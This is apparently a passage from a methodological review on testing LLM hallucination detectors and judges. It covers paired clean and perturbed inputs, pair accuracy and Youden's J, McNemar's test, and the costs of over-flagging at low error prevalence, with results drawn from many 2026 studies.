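A working detector can appear to give almost everything the same verdict if the software records its verdicts incorrectly. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a judge that marked answers CORRECT or INCORRECT. The software checked for "CORRECT" first and found it inside "INCORRECT", so it recorded every answer marked INCORRECT as correct. The researchers noticed the bug because the results showed no wrong answers, though they had already read some in the transcripts. They fixed it by matching whole words and checking for "INCORRECT" first.

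Missing verdicts can cause a milder version of the problem. When Cichoń and Dmitruk limited GPT-5.2 to 1,024 tokens, 19.3% of its replies had no verdict line. Raising the limit to 4,096 reduced that to 0.6%. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the software couldn't read about 24% of one judge's verdicts, probably because the researchers allowed it only 128 tokens for reasoning.

If a share *u* of replies lack a verdict and the software records them as flags by default, the false positive rate rises from *F* to *u* + (1 − *u*)*F*. With 19.3% of verdicts missing, a rate of 10% becomes 27%. This is a serious distortion, but a good detector would look collapsed only if far more verdicts were missing. Choosing a different default doesn't solve the problem. When Cichoń and Dmitruk had other language models read the replies without a verdict line, those models classified between 44% and 57% of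 them as "vulnerable".

Unreadable replies therefore need their own category. *SLMJury* (2026) records them as undefined, and *JudgeSense* (2026) also separates them from the judge's refusals to answer. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends forcing the judge to use a fixed format, and its reruns stop if more than 1% of replies are unreadable. The quickest way to check the software is to give it a few handwritten replies of each kind and see what it records.

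### Remedies tested on both classes

A remedy that reduces false alarms may simply make the detector accept more of everything, so it has to be tested on faulty inputs too. Jin and Chen did this with a filter for their longest prompt. When a model flagged a program and offered a fix, the filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original program passed, the filter removed the flag. These are the results on MBPP, from a separate run of the prompt:

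| Model | Correct programs flagged, before → after | Buggy programs flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% → 40.0% | 100% → 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% → 10.2% | 88.9% → 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% → 27.2% | 94.7% → 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.8% → 23.6% | 98.5% → 98.3% |
| Mistral Small | 74.1% → 43.5% | 95.7% → 95.3% |

The filter removed many false alarms and lost almost no correct flags, but it had access to the benchmark's own tests. A user with a good set of tests could run them on the original program without asking a model, and most hallucination detectors have no comparable check to run.

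Recalibration has also been tested on both classes, with more modest results. A new threshold stopped the 62-fact judge from flagging nearly every clinical note, but the judge then missed most omissions. Retuning ReDeEP on Dolly left its recall unchanged and raised its precision from about 0.39 to 0.44.

The evidence on tolerance instructions is weaker. Nine of the fourteen models in the accounts test collapsed even though Panda had told them to ignore small rounding differences. The test had no version without this instruction, so the instruction may have helped a little. In a second, untested prompt about missing lines, Panda also tells the model to say when it has too little information to judge.

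An "uncertain" verdict could help with cases like that, but it can also hide a detector's mistakes, because a detector that always answers "uncertain" raises no false alarms and accepts no errors. Qwen3 often answered "Not Enough Evidence" for claims that the evidence supported, but those results don't show whether it would have done better without that option.

Better software for reading the detector's verdicts doesn't always help either. Cichoń and Dmitruk replaced their program with three language models, and pair accuracy changed by a median of 0.001. With the longest output limit, GPT-5.2 gave a readable verdict every time but still flagged both functions in 82% of pairs.

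For six smaller models, a simple classifier trained on the activations ranked the flawed function above the fixed one in 81–82% of pairs, compared with 50–57% for the models' own verdicts. The activations therefore contained useful information that the verdicts didn't reflect. Some of that information may only have indicated that the code had been patched, since the classifier responded to code that the fixes had added.

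## How should a test with clean and perturbed inputs be built, scored and reported?

Suppose a detector flags a contract with a wrong date. It may have detected the error, or it may flag every contract. To find out, we can give it the same contract with the right date. If it flags both versions, the wrong date probably didn't cause the first flag. Repeating this with many documents gives a paired test, which measures recall and clean-input accuracy on texts that differ only in the error.

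### Building the pairs

A paired test takes six steps:

1. Choose documents that are valid by the standard the detector will apply, and have someone check them.
2. Copy each document and insert one error into the copy. Record what changed and where.
3. Confirm that a reader could find the error in the text the detector will receive, and that the error changes the correct verdict.
4. Keep the original as a control, in the same format as the copy.
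5. Shuffle the documents, remove file names and other labels, and give the detector one document at a time, with no memory of the others.
6. Score the verdicts on both the copies and the originals.

The third step is easy to skip. Three of Panda's inserted errors would have failed it, because they weren't visible in the formatted accounts. It can also be unclear whether an edit changes the correct verdict. *NumPert* replaces the numbers in true claims with # signs and counts the results as false. Without examples in the prompt, the models flagged only 11–26% of these claims as false. A claim with its number hidden isn't clearly false, so accepting it may be reasonable, and these low rates don't necessarily show a strong lean toward accepting claims.

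The detector should receive one document at a time, as it would in real use. Providing the clean and perturbed versions together makes guessing easier. A detector told that exactly one of them contains an error can pick the right one half the time by chance.

A harmless edit makes a useful second control, because a detector may react to any edit, whether or not it introduces an error. *NumPert* turns "25 percent" into "between 20 and 30 percent", which is still true, and into "between 30 and 40 percent", which is false. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning or examples:

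| Claim | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original true claim | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| Range that includes the true number | 43.9% | 56.1% |
| Range that excludes the true number | 6.9% | 93.1% |

Youden's J (recall minus the false positive rate) is 0.76 with the original claims as controls but 0.37 with the harmless ranges as controls, so about half of the model's apparent skill was a reaction to ranges in general. Some flags on harmless ranges may be defensible, since a vague claim can mislead, but a test without the harmless edits would not have revealed the problem.

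### Pair accuracy

The useful detector in the earlier example flagged 40 of 50 perturbed documents and 5 of 50 clean ones. If its two verdicts on each pair were independent, the pairs would split like this:

| | Clean version accepted | Clean version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed version flagged | 36 pairs (both right) | 4 pairs |
| Perturbed version accepted | 9 pairs | 1 pair (both wrong) |

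Pair accuracy is the share of pairs with both verdicts right, here 36/50 or 72%.

A detector that always gives the same verdict gets one member of every pair right, so its pair accuracy is 0. A detector that flags at random with probability *q* flags the perturbed version with probability *q* and accepts the clean version with probability 1 − *q*, so it gets both right with probability *q*(1 − *q*). This peaks at 0.25 when *q* is 0.5 and falls to about 0.03 when *q* is 0.97.

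A pair accuracy clearly above 0.25 therefore can't come from random flagging. But a lower value doesn't prove that a detector is flagging at random, because pair accuracy can't exceed either recall or clean-input accuracy. A detector that flags 97% of perturbed documents and 85% of clean ones performs better than chance, but its pair accuracy is at most 0.15.

The pairs with both verdicts wrong solve this problem. Let *a* be the share of pairs with both verdicts right, *b* the share with both wrong, and *c* the share with both members flagged. Recall is *a* + *c* and the false positive rate is *b* + *c*, so

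J = (*a* + *c*) − (*b* + *c*) = *a* − *b*

In the example, J is (36 − 1)/50 = 0.70. On average, random flagging gets both verdicts wrong in as many pairs as it gets both right, so its expected J is 0 at any flag rate.

Recall and clean-input accuracy determine J, but not pair accuracy. If a detector flags 40 of 50 perturbed documents and 5 of their 50 clean counterparts, both verdicts could be wrong in 0 to 5 pairs, so pair accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. Readers can calculate all of these scores if a paper publishes the counts for all four pair outcomes.

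### Comparing two detectors

McNemar's test compares two detectors on the same inputs, using only those that exactly one detector classifies correctly. Inputs that both get right or both get wrong do not help show which is better. If the detectors are equally good, each remaining input is equally likely to favour either one. The exact *p*-value is twice the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each of these inputs, gives a split at least as uneven in the same direction.

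Suppose the useful detector gets 36 pairs right and a rival gets 30. If the useful detector alone is right on 8 pairs and the rival alone on 2, the *p*-value is 2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024 ≈ 0.11. If the split is 6 to 0, the lead is still six pairs, but the *p*-value is 2/64 ≈ 0.03. The *p*-value can't be computed from the two totals alone, so papers should publish each detector's verdict on every item.

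This example treats each pair as one item because its two members share almost all of their text and so are not independent. Separate tests on the clean and perturbed inputs can then show where the difference lies.

The results of *HalluPeer* on real peer reviews show why both tests matter. Annotators found hallucinations in 20 of 1,161 reviews. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B flagged all 20 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 17. Qwen caught the three that Claude missed, but the *p*-value is 2/8 = 0.25, so a ranking by recall would put Qwen first because of a difference that could easily be chance. On the 1,141 clean reviews, Qwen flagged about 252 and Claude about 3, a gap far too large to be chance.

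### Matched answers about replaced documents

A test can also have matched inputs without inserting errors into documents. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether LLM judges notice when an answer cites an outdated document. They used 48 cases from the index of RFCs, the technical documents that define internet standards, in which one document had replaced another. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date. The test had four kinds of answer:

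| Kind of answer | What it cites | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old document, for a date after its replacement | Flag |
| Control | The new document, for the same date | Accept |
| Date control | The old document, for a date before the new one existed | Accept |
| Decoy | A different old document, which a newer one updates but doesn't replace | Accept |

A fault and its date control contain the same answer and differ only in the date in the question. A judge that flags old documents without checking that date will catch the fault but wrongly flag the control. The decoy identifies judges that flag any old document when a newer one on the same subject is available.

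Shah and colleagues also scored the judge's reason. A fault counted as caught only if the judge identified the cited document as replaced. A flag raised for the wrong reason, as GPT-4.1's may have been on the faulty accounts, did not count. The reason also matters for correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of the 48 controls, but never because the document was out of date. Counting every objection as a flag would have given it a false positive rate of 46%.

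The judges first received only the titles, dates and abstracts of the two documents. The counts are out of 48, and the last row comes from a pilot without decoys.

| Judge | Faults caught | Controls flagged | Date controls flagged | Decoys flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
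| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 23 | 43 | not tested |

Qwen caught more faults than Claude, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls, so its J on those two kinds of answer was −0.02. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut these false alarms to 5. The published scores imply that Qwen still caught 43 faults, so the original prompt caused much of the problem.

The decoy results are harder to interpret. Every decoy that a judge flagged had almost the same title as the newer document, which suggests the judges treated similarity as a sign of replacement. Some of the newer documents also introduced a new version of a protocol, and a reader might reasonably prefer to cite those.

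Shah and colleagues then gave the judges a line from a record of which documents were still in force. With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 faults, as a simple lookup would. The researchers next removed half of the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record lists document as "in force" | Same line, labelled unverified | Same line, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
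|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini and Gemma accepted nearly all of these faults because of one line in the prompt. With the warning, every judge except Gemma caught most of the faults it had stopped catching, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 had flagged no decoys with the unlabelled record. With the warning it flagged 8 of 48, the same number as with no record. A test with only faults would have missed these false alarms and made the warning look like a pure improvement.

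With so few items, the evidence for some of these changes is weaker than it looks. Claude regained eight catches with the warning and lost none, which gives a *p*-value of 0.008 on its own. But this was one of twelve comparisons, which makes a lucky result more likely. Shah and colleagues used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. This raised Claude's *p*-value to 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

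### Keeping the members of a pair apart

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of clean and hallucinated samples in English and Chinese, including records of AI agents at work. For testing, they drew smaller balanced sets and never put both members of a pair in the same set.

If each source text appears only once, either clean or perturbed, a test set of a given size covers twice as many source texts as one that includes both versions. A detector also can't find an error by comparing the two versions, even if it remembers earlier inputs, and the usual formulas for independent samples apply without adjustment.

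The main drawback of an unpaired set is that it can't be used to calculate pair accuracy. Its clean and perturbed texts also differ in topic and difficulty, which can make J less precise. Suppose a detector flags both members of 80% of pairs, accepts both members of 10%, gets both right in 8% and gets both wrong in 2%. Its J is 0.06. With 50 pairs, the standard error of J is 0.044. With 50 clean and 50 perturbed texts from different sources, it is 0.071, and matching the precision of the pairs would take about 2.6 times as many texts. Pairing helps most with detectors like this one, which usually give both members of a pair the same verdict. It makes no difference to the precision for the useful detector, whose verdicts were independent in the earlier example.

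HaluFake, one part of HaluCheck, consists entirely of invented encyclopedia entries, so it has no clean texts. Qwen3-8B had a recall of 95.9% on the English entries. On HaluReal, a balanced set of real and altered facts, its accuracy in English was 53.75%, while giving every text the same label would score 50%. If its recall on HaluReal was also 95.9%, it correctly classified only about 12% of the clean texts.

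HaluCheck also gives half credit for the answer "uncertain", which makes recall harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of only 53.4% on the English HaluFake entries, but it answered "uncertain" for 93.2% of them. These figures imply that it flagged the other 6.8% and accepted none of the invented entries, while Qwen3-8B, which had much higher recall, accepted about 3% of them.

### Clues left by the editing

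An edited document can contain signs of the edit, such as the odd decimals in some of Panda's accounts. A detector could use these signs to do well on both members of a pair without checking any facts.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found this kind of problem in several popular test sets. In four of the six they studied, the prompt contained the answer text, and in HaluEval it contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer. A baseline they built to compare the wording of the two answers, without using the model's internal state, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

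Their own detector, DRIFT, uses a language model's internal activations. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. The drop may have two causes, because the new test removed HaluEval's clues and replaced planted errors with natural ones. The clues didn't help every detector, since SAPLMA had an AUROC of only 0.54 on the same HaluEval data.

A test can still contain clues when its answers are freely written. On HaluBench, where the models answered freely, the wording baseline still had an AUROC of 0.77. On RAGTruth, most detectors were close to chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu give a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all the detectors, though their detailed results include one at 0.39 and another at 0.78.

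To check for clues, a researcher can train a simple classifier to separate the clean and perturbed texts without access to the source. If it does much better than chance, the texts probably contain a clue, although a classifier with general knowledge might also recognise some false statements. Qiu and colleagues instead compared the texts' average perplexity under a language model, which is higher for less predictable text. It was 12.14 for hallucinated English texts and 11.05 for clean ones. The gap is small, but individual texts could still contain a telltale pattern. The date control in the RFC test avoids the problem more directly, because the answer has exactly the same wording as the fault.

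### Clean documents that contain errors

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, point out that planting errors does not guarantee correct labels. The supposedly clean texts may contain natural hallucinations, and a model told to write a hallucination may fail to produce one.

Suppose a share *e* of the "clean" documents actually contain errors. If the detector has recall *R* on those errors and a true false positive rate of *F*, its measured false positive rate is

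(1 − *e*)*F* + *eR*

With *e* = 5%, *F* = 2% and *R* = 80%, the measured false positive rate is 5.9%, almost three times the true rate. A perfect detector would have a measured rate of 5%.

The size of this problem depends on the standard for calling a document clean. Under the clinical judge's standard of about 62 facts per consultation, hardly any note was clean. Reviewers should therefore apply the same standard as the detector, without seeing its verdicts. They should also check some of the clean documents that the detector accepted, because reviewing only its apparent false alarms can raise its score but never lower it.

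The perturbed documents need checking too. When Qiu and colleagues inspected 100 samples from each part of HaluCheck, about 98% of the edits to ordinary texts were valid, compared with 92% of the edits to English agent records and 84% of the edits to Chinese ones.

### Planted errors unlike natural ones

Even a valid planted error may be easier to find than a natural one. Chen and colleagues report that a trained detector had an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, which contains hallucinations that a model wrote on request. On two sets of natural hallucinations, its F1 was between 66% and 69%. The lower prevalence of hallucinations in the natural sets reduces F1 but explains very little of the gap, because a detector with 99.6% recall and 99.6% accuracy on clean inputs would still have an F1 of about 99% at a prevalence of 29%.

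Planted errors can still be useful for ranking detectors. Qiu and colleagues also tested their 14 models on natural hallucinations. For ordinary texts, the correlation between accuracy on planted errors and accuracy on natural ones was 0.87 in Chinese and 0.95 in English. For English agent records, it was only 0.17, so accuracy on planted errors was a poor predictor of accuracy on natural ones.

A good test therefore also includes a smaller set of natural errors. Researchers can turn these into pairs by correcting the error in each faulty document, which is how pairs of flawed and fixed program functions arise. Corrections can leave clues of their own, so these pairs need the same checks as pairs with planted errors.

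### How many clean inputs are enough?

A detector that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise many in use. If its actual false positive rate is *F*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent clean inputs is (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest plausible *F* is the one at which this chance becomes very small.

| Clean inputs, none flagged | 95% upper bound | Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval |
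|---|---|---|
| 43 | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The middle column gives the false-alarm rate at which a test would have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. This bound is about 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three". The last column uses 2.5%, because a two-sided interval splits its 5% between the two ends. The 8.2% limit given earlier for Claude Sonnet 4 on Panda's 43 clean accounts comes from the first row. A test needs about 300 clean inputs with no false alarms to bring the upper bound down to 1%, or about 370 for the two-sided interval.

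These numbers hold only if the detector raises no false alarms on the clean inputs. With one false alarm, the upper bound stays below 1% only if there are at least about 470 clean inputs. Making many faulty copies of each document doesn't lower the bound, because the number of clean originals stays the same. Running the detector ten times on 43 documents doesn't produce 430 independent clean inputs either.

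The test also needs enough faulty inputs to estimate recall precisely. In the peer-review test, Qwen flagged all 20 hallucinated reviews, but the 95% interval for its recall extends down to 83%.

### What to report

A report on the useful detector could look like this. The last three rows are invented to complete the example.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Recall | 40 of 50, or 80% (95% interval 67–89%) |
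| Clean-input accuracy | 45 of 50, or 90% (95% interval 79–96%) |
| Pairs | 36 both right, 1 both wrong, 4 both flagged, 9 both accepted |
| Prevalence | 50% |
| F1 | 0.84 (flag-all 0.67, accept-all 0) |
| Accuracy | 85% (flag-all 50%, accept-all 50%) |
| Threshold | 0.65, chosen on separate documents before the test |
| Unparsed answers | 2 of 100, counted as wrong |
| Clean inputs accepted, by type | 28 of 30 contracts, 17 of 20 tables |

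A detector should beat the constant baselines by a margin that allows for chance. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) used such a margin in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, where they tested a heavily compressed language model. The model scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 62.7% on three two-choice tests while giving the same answer to every question. Malik and colleagues therefore credited it with an ability only if its accuracy beat both chance and the score from always giving the most common answer by two standard errors, and its balanced accuracy beat chance by the same margin.

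On Panda's accounts, GPT-4.1 would fail both conditions of this guard. Gemma 3 27B would pass on balanced accuracy but fail on plain accuracy, because its 61.9% is too close to the 59.0% from flagging everything. The balanced condition seems more useful for a hallucination detector, since the plain-accuracy condition depends on how common hallucinations are in the test set and can reject a detector with real skill.

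The rule for scoring a judge's unreadable replies also affects the results. Shah and colleagues counted such a reply as a miss when the answer being judged had a fault and as a false alarm when it was correct. This is harsh on a judge with formatting problems, but it prevents a judge from gaining by giving unreadable replies. A report should give the number of unreadable replies so that readers can apply a different rule.

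If a detector lists several findings per document, the false positive rate doesn't measure how many false findings a user has to read. *OptArgus* (2026), a system that checks AI-written optimisation models, therefore reports both the share of its 484 clean cases with no findings and the average number of findings per clean case.

False alarms often come from one kind of clean input. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), one check raised seven false alarms, six of them on faithful outputs that wrote amounts in forms like "$5 million". An overall false-alarm rate would not have shown that a formatting fix could remove most of them.

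The same problem can hide behind an excellent overall score. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, built a verifier that checks the outputs of scientific software. They tuned it until it classified all 35,873 development cases correctly, then froze it and tested it on 1,200 new ones:

| New cases | Number | Verifier's mistakes |
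|---|---|---|
| Valid structured outputs | 376 | 0 |
| Invalid structured outputs | 752 | 2 |
| Valid geometric outputs | 24 | 6 |
| Invalid geometric outputs | 48 | 1 |

The verifier agreed with 99.25% of the labels, but it rejected 6 of the 24 valid geometric outputs (25%). All six described the correct surface with a different mesh of polygons. Because there were only 24 cases, the 95% interval for this false positive rate is wide, roughly 12–45%. The errors barely affected the overall score because valid geometric outputs made up only 2% of the test. If the verifier had rejected all 24, it would still have agreed with 97.75% of the labels.

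## When is over-flagging tolerable in use, and what does it cost?

Over-flagging can be tolerable when a missed error does far more harm than a needless check. A nurse who follows a wrong dose may injure a patient, but rechecking a correct dose takes only a minute. If one missed error is as bad as a thousand needless checks, a detector that raises hundreds of false alarms for each error it finds is still worth having. *HalluPeer* makes a milder case for recall in its test on real peer reviews, where hallucinations are rare. A sensitive detector reduces the amount of material to check, and a person or a stronger model then checks what it flagged.

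Whether over-flagging is tolerable depends on how many checks it takes to find one more error, how much harm that error would do, and whether someone checks each flag before acting on it.

### Precision when errors are rare

Suppose a share *p* of *N* texts contain an error. A detector with recall *R* and false positive rate *F* correctly flags *pRN* texts and wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*FN*, so its precision is

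*pR* / [*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

Dividing the wrong flags by the correct ones gives the number of false alarms per error found:

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*F*/*R*)

At 2% prevalence the first factor is 49, so even if *F* is a tenth of *R*, the detector raises about five false alarms for each error it finds.

The citation checkers that Kim and colleagues tested have false positive rates from 4.3% to 70.2%. If each had a recall of 95%, their precision at 2% prevalence would range from 31% to 2.7%. Their actual recall is lower, and the tool with the fewest false alarms also finds the fewest errors. That tool only checks whether a citation's DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, resolves. The table applies the measured rates to a conference with 10,000 citations, 200 of them faulty.

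| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Errors found (of 200) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 44 | 421 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 95 | 490 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 181 | 1,509 | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 183 | 1,578 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 167 | 4,028 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 182 | 6,880 | 2.6% |
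| Flag-all | 100% | 100% | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% |

At five minutes per check, working through DeepSeek-V3.2's flags would take about 590 hours, compared with 830 hours for checking every citation. A citation it flags is only slightly more likely to be faulty than one picked at random. Smaller models were worse. Several open models with up to 32 billion parameters flagged more than 95% of all entries. They would be cheap to run but would leave nearly all of the checking to people.

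The assumed 2% prevalence may be too high. Kim and colleagues cite an audit by the company GPTZero that found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. That is 1.1% of papers, and the share of citations that were fabricated must be much lower if most references in those papers were real. At 0.5% prevalence, Opus 4.7's precision would be 2.9%. However, about half of the 341 citations in a set written by ChatGPT were hallucinated. At that prevalence, Opus 4.7's precision would be about 85% if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

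Those rates can change, though. Kim and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 7.2% for Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, under the same model name. At its September recall, that increase would lower its precision at 2% prevalence from 20% to 11%. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers published after its training data ended, and new conference submissions will cite many recent papers.

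### How much must a missed error cost?

Low precision alone doesn't make a detector a bad choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision in the table, but it misses more than half of the faulty citations. Assigning a penalty to each miss would make the comparison fairer.

In *HalluPeer*, 20 of the 1,161 peer reviews contained hallucinations. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews to do so. Claude Opus 4.7, with a false positive rate of 0.3%, flagged 20 reviews, 17 of which contained hallucinations. Suppose that missing one hallucination is as bad as having to check *m* reviews, and that a person who checks a flagged review always reaches the right verdict.

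| Policy | Reviews to check | Hallucinations missed | Total cost in checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 20 | 20*m* |
| Check Claude's flags | 20 | 3 | 20 + 3*m* |
| Check Qwen's flags | 272 | 0 | 272 |
| Check everything | 1,161 | 0 | 1,161 |

Claude and Qwen are equally good choices when 20 + 3*m* = 272, or *m* = 84. (Counting only false alarms gives 83.) Claude is the better choice below that value and Qwen above it. If checking a review against its paper takes half an hour, Qwen is worth using only if catching one more hallucination justifies 42 hours of work.

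A detector that flags every review belongs in the last row. Someone who checks all of its flags reads all 1,161 reviews, so it saves no checking, however harmful a miss is. If misses are so harmful that every review needs a check, the detector is unnecessary.

The figure of 84 is rough because it rests on three reviews. If Qwen had missed one of the 20, its advantage would shrink to two catches and the break-even point would rise to about 125 checks. Reading everything would then become the best policy once avoiding a miss was worth more than about 890 checks. Precision may also be lower elsewhere. When annotators inspected 200 consecutive flags from a larger collection of reviews, they confirmed only 11, or one in 18. Some of the false alarms came from reviewers repeating exaggerated claims from the papers.

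The same method works for any two detectors. The more sensitive one is worth using if a miss costs more than the number of extra flags divided by the number of extra catches. Applied to the 10,000 citations and the twelve language models that worked without database access, it gives:

| Cost of a missed citation | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 checks | Check nothing |
| 6 to 13 checks | Check Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags |
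| 13 to about 490 checks | Check the flags of Claude Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6 |
| More than about 490 checks | Check everything |

The other nine models are never the best choice, however heavily we weight missed errors against false alarms. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, finds slightly fewer errors than Sonnet 4.6 and raises more than four times as many false alarms.

A false alarm can harm authors as well as waste the time needed to dismiss it. Kim and colleagues point out that a flag on a citation accuses a named author. In 2026, the machine learning conference ICLR rejected papers without review if they had confirmed hallucinated citations, and it reported that its automated checker had a significant false positive rate. Confirming each flag protects authors from wrongful rejection but brings back all the work of checking.

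### Flags on harmless text

Where errors are common, a detector can over-flag heavily and still produce a manageable number of flags per error. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot for Indian consumer law. Each conversation contained about four hallucinations.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False flags per correct flag |
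|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 98.4% | 27.9% | 2.6 |
| LettuceDetect | 96.9% | 30.6% | 2.3 |
| HalluDetect, with GPT-4o mini | 94.3% | 54.3% | 0.8 |
| HalluDetect, with Llama 3.1 | 80.6% | 54.6% | 0.8 |

A lawyer using either of the first two would read three or four flags for each real error, which seems tolerable if bad advice could lose someone a case. But many of the false flags were on text that nobody needs to check. LettuceDetect flagged polite phrases and a question about whether the user had any evidence. A reader who keeps finding flags like these may start to skim them and miss real errors that the detector flagged.

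It is unclear how close the first two detectors came to collapse, because the comparison doesn't include the share of clean text that each accepted.

HalluDetect, built by Anaokar and colleagues, filters possible hallucinations by severity. One prompt lists them, and a second scores each from 1 to 5 and drops those below 4. In a conversation about consumer courts in the state of Tripura, the first prompt listed the name of a state commission, two phone numbers and the closing words "Feel free to ask". The second scored the commission's name 4, the phone numbers 5 and the closing words 1, so the filter dropped only the closing words.

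With GPT-4o mini, HalluDetect had slightly lower recall than LettuceDetect but raised far fewer flags. Based on the average rates, LettuceDetect raises roughly 55 extra flags for each additional hallucination it finds. However, the comparison probably favours HalluDetect, because the annotators started from its output and then looked for what it had missed. They could easily have overlooked errors it had not flagged.

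### A second model to sort the flags

Many systems use a sensitive detector first and a more careful model second. The second model can remove false alarms, but it can't recover anything the first one missed, and it may dismiss some correct flags.

In the peer-review example, a second stage may do no more than reduce the number of reviews Claude Opus 4.7 reads, from 1,161 to the 272 that Qwen flagged. Suppose Claude gives those 272 the same verdicts as before. It will again dismiss the three hallucinations it missed the first time, so the two models together will find 17, the same number as Claude alone. A second stage preserves Qwen's extra recall only if it recognises errors that Claude doesn't.

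*MAM-AI* evaluated its medical assistant outside the app, in two stages. Lynx-70B compared 2,989 answers per configuration with the correct guideline passages. GPT-5 then sorted Lynx's flags into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases, and only the first two counted as hallucinations. In the configuration chosen for the app, 99 flags counted as hallucinations and 33 were omissions or refusals.

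Those counts imply a precision of 75%, but the paper reports 36–57% for Lynx. The counts leave out the unclear cases, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, Lynx passed roughly 2,800 of the 2,989 answers, so it was far from flagging everything.

Lynx's recall is harder to judge. The paper describes it as high, but GPT-5 also reviewed 50 of the answers that Lynx had passed in each configuration, and extrapolating from that sample raises the chosen configuration's hallucination rate from 3.3% to 23.1%. Lynx would then have caught only about one hallucination in seven. The paper treats this estimate as unreliable, with good reason. GPT-5 counted sound medical detail as unsupported if it wasn't in the three passages supplied, which penalized long answers and put the estimated hallucination rate for one large model at 96%.

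Kim and colleagues instead use a rule-based checker to settle the clear cases and send only the undecided citations, 237 of 1,119, to a language model that can search databases. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, recall was 99.0% and the false positive rate was 3.7%, which would give a precision of 35% at 2% prevalence. Because the second stage receives undecided citations and not just flagged ones, it can raise recall as well as reduce false alarms. They treat these figures as an upper bound on performance because they developed the checker alongside the benchmark.

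The rule for combining several checks also affects both recall and over-flagging. In another of their tests, flagging every citation missing from at least one of three databases caught 83.5% of the faulty citations but also flagged 72.9% of the valid ones. Flagging only citations missing from all three reduced the share of valid citations flagged to 4.9%, but caught only 25.1% of the faulty ones.

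### When a flag changes the text

A false alarm costs only time if a person checks it. In an automatic system, it can also damage a correct answer.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes a system that edits answers without human review. A fine-tuned detector first flagged 916 of 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, including 176 that human annotators had marked as clean. A second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, then judged each claim in the flagged answers. Among the claims that the researchers could match to the annotations, Qwen caught 85.8% of the unsupported ones and accepted about 73% of the supported ones, but only 40.1% of its 2,584 flags were correct.

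The first detector flagged 176 clean answers, and the system edited 147 of them (83.5%). It left the 1,581 unflagged clean answers alone, so it changed about 8% of all the clean answers in the test.

The system could delete a flagged claim, replace it with text from the source, or rewrite it. Deletion kept 74.6% of the text in the 176 clean answers, while the version that tried rewriting first kept 90.0%. Keeping more text doesn't always preserve the meaning. In one answer, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's "classy and casual" ambiance with a source sentence describing the menu as scattered and overwhelming.

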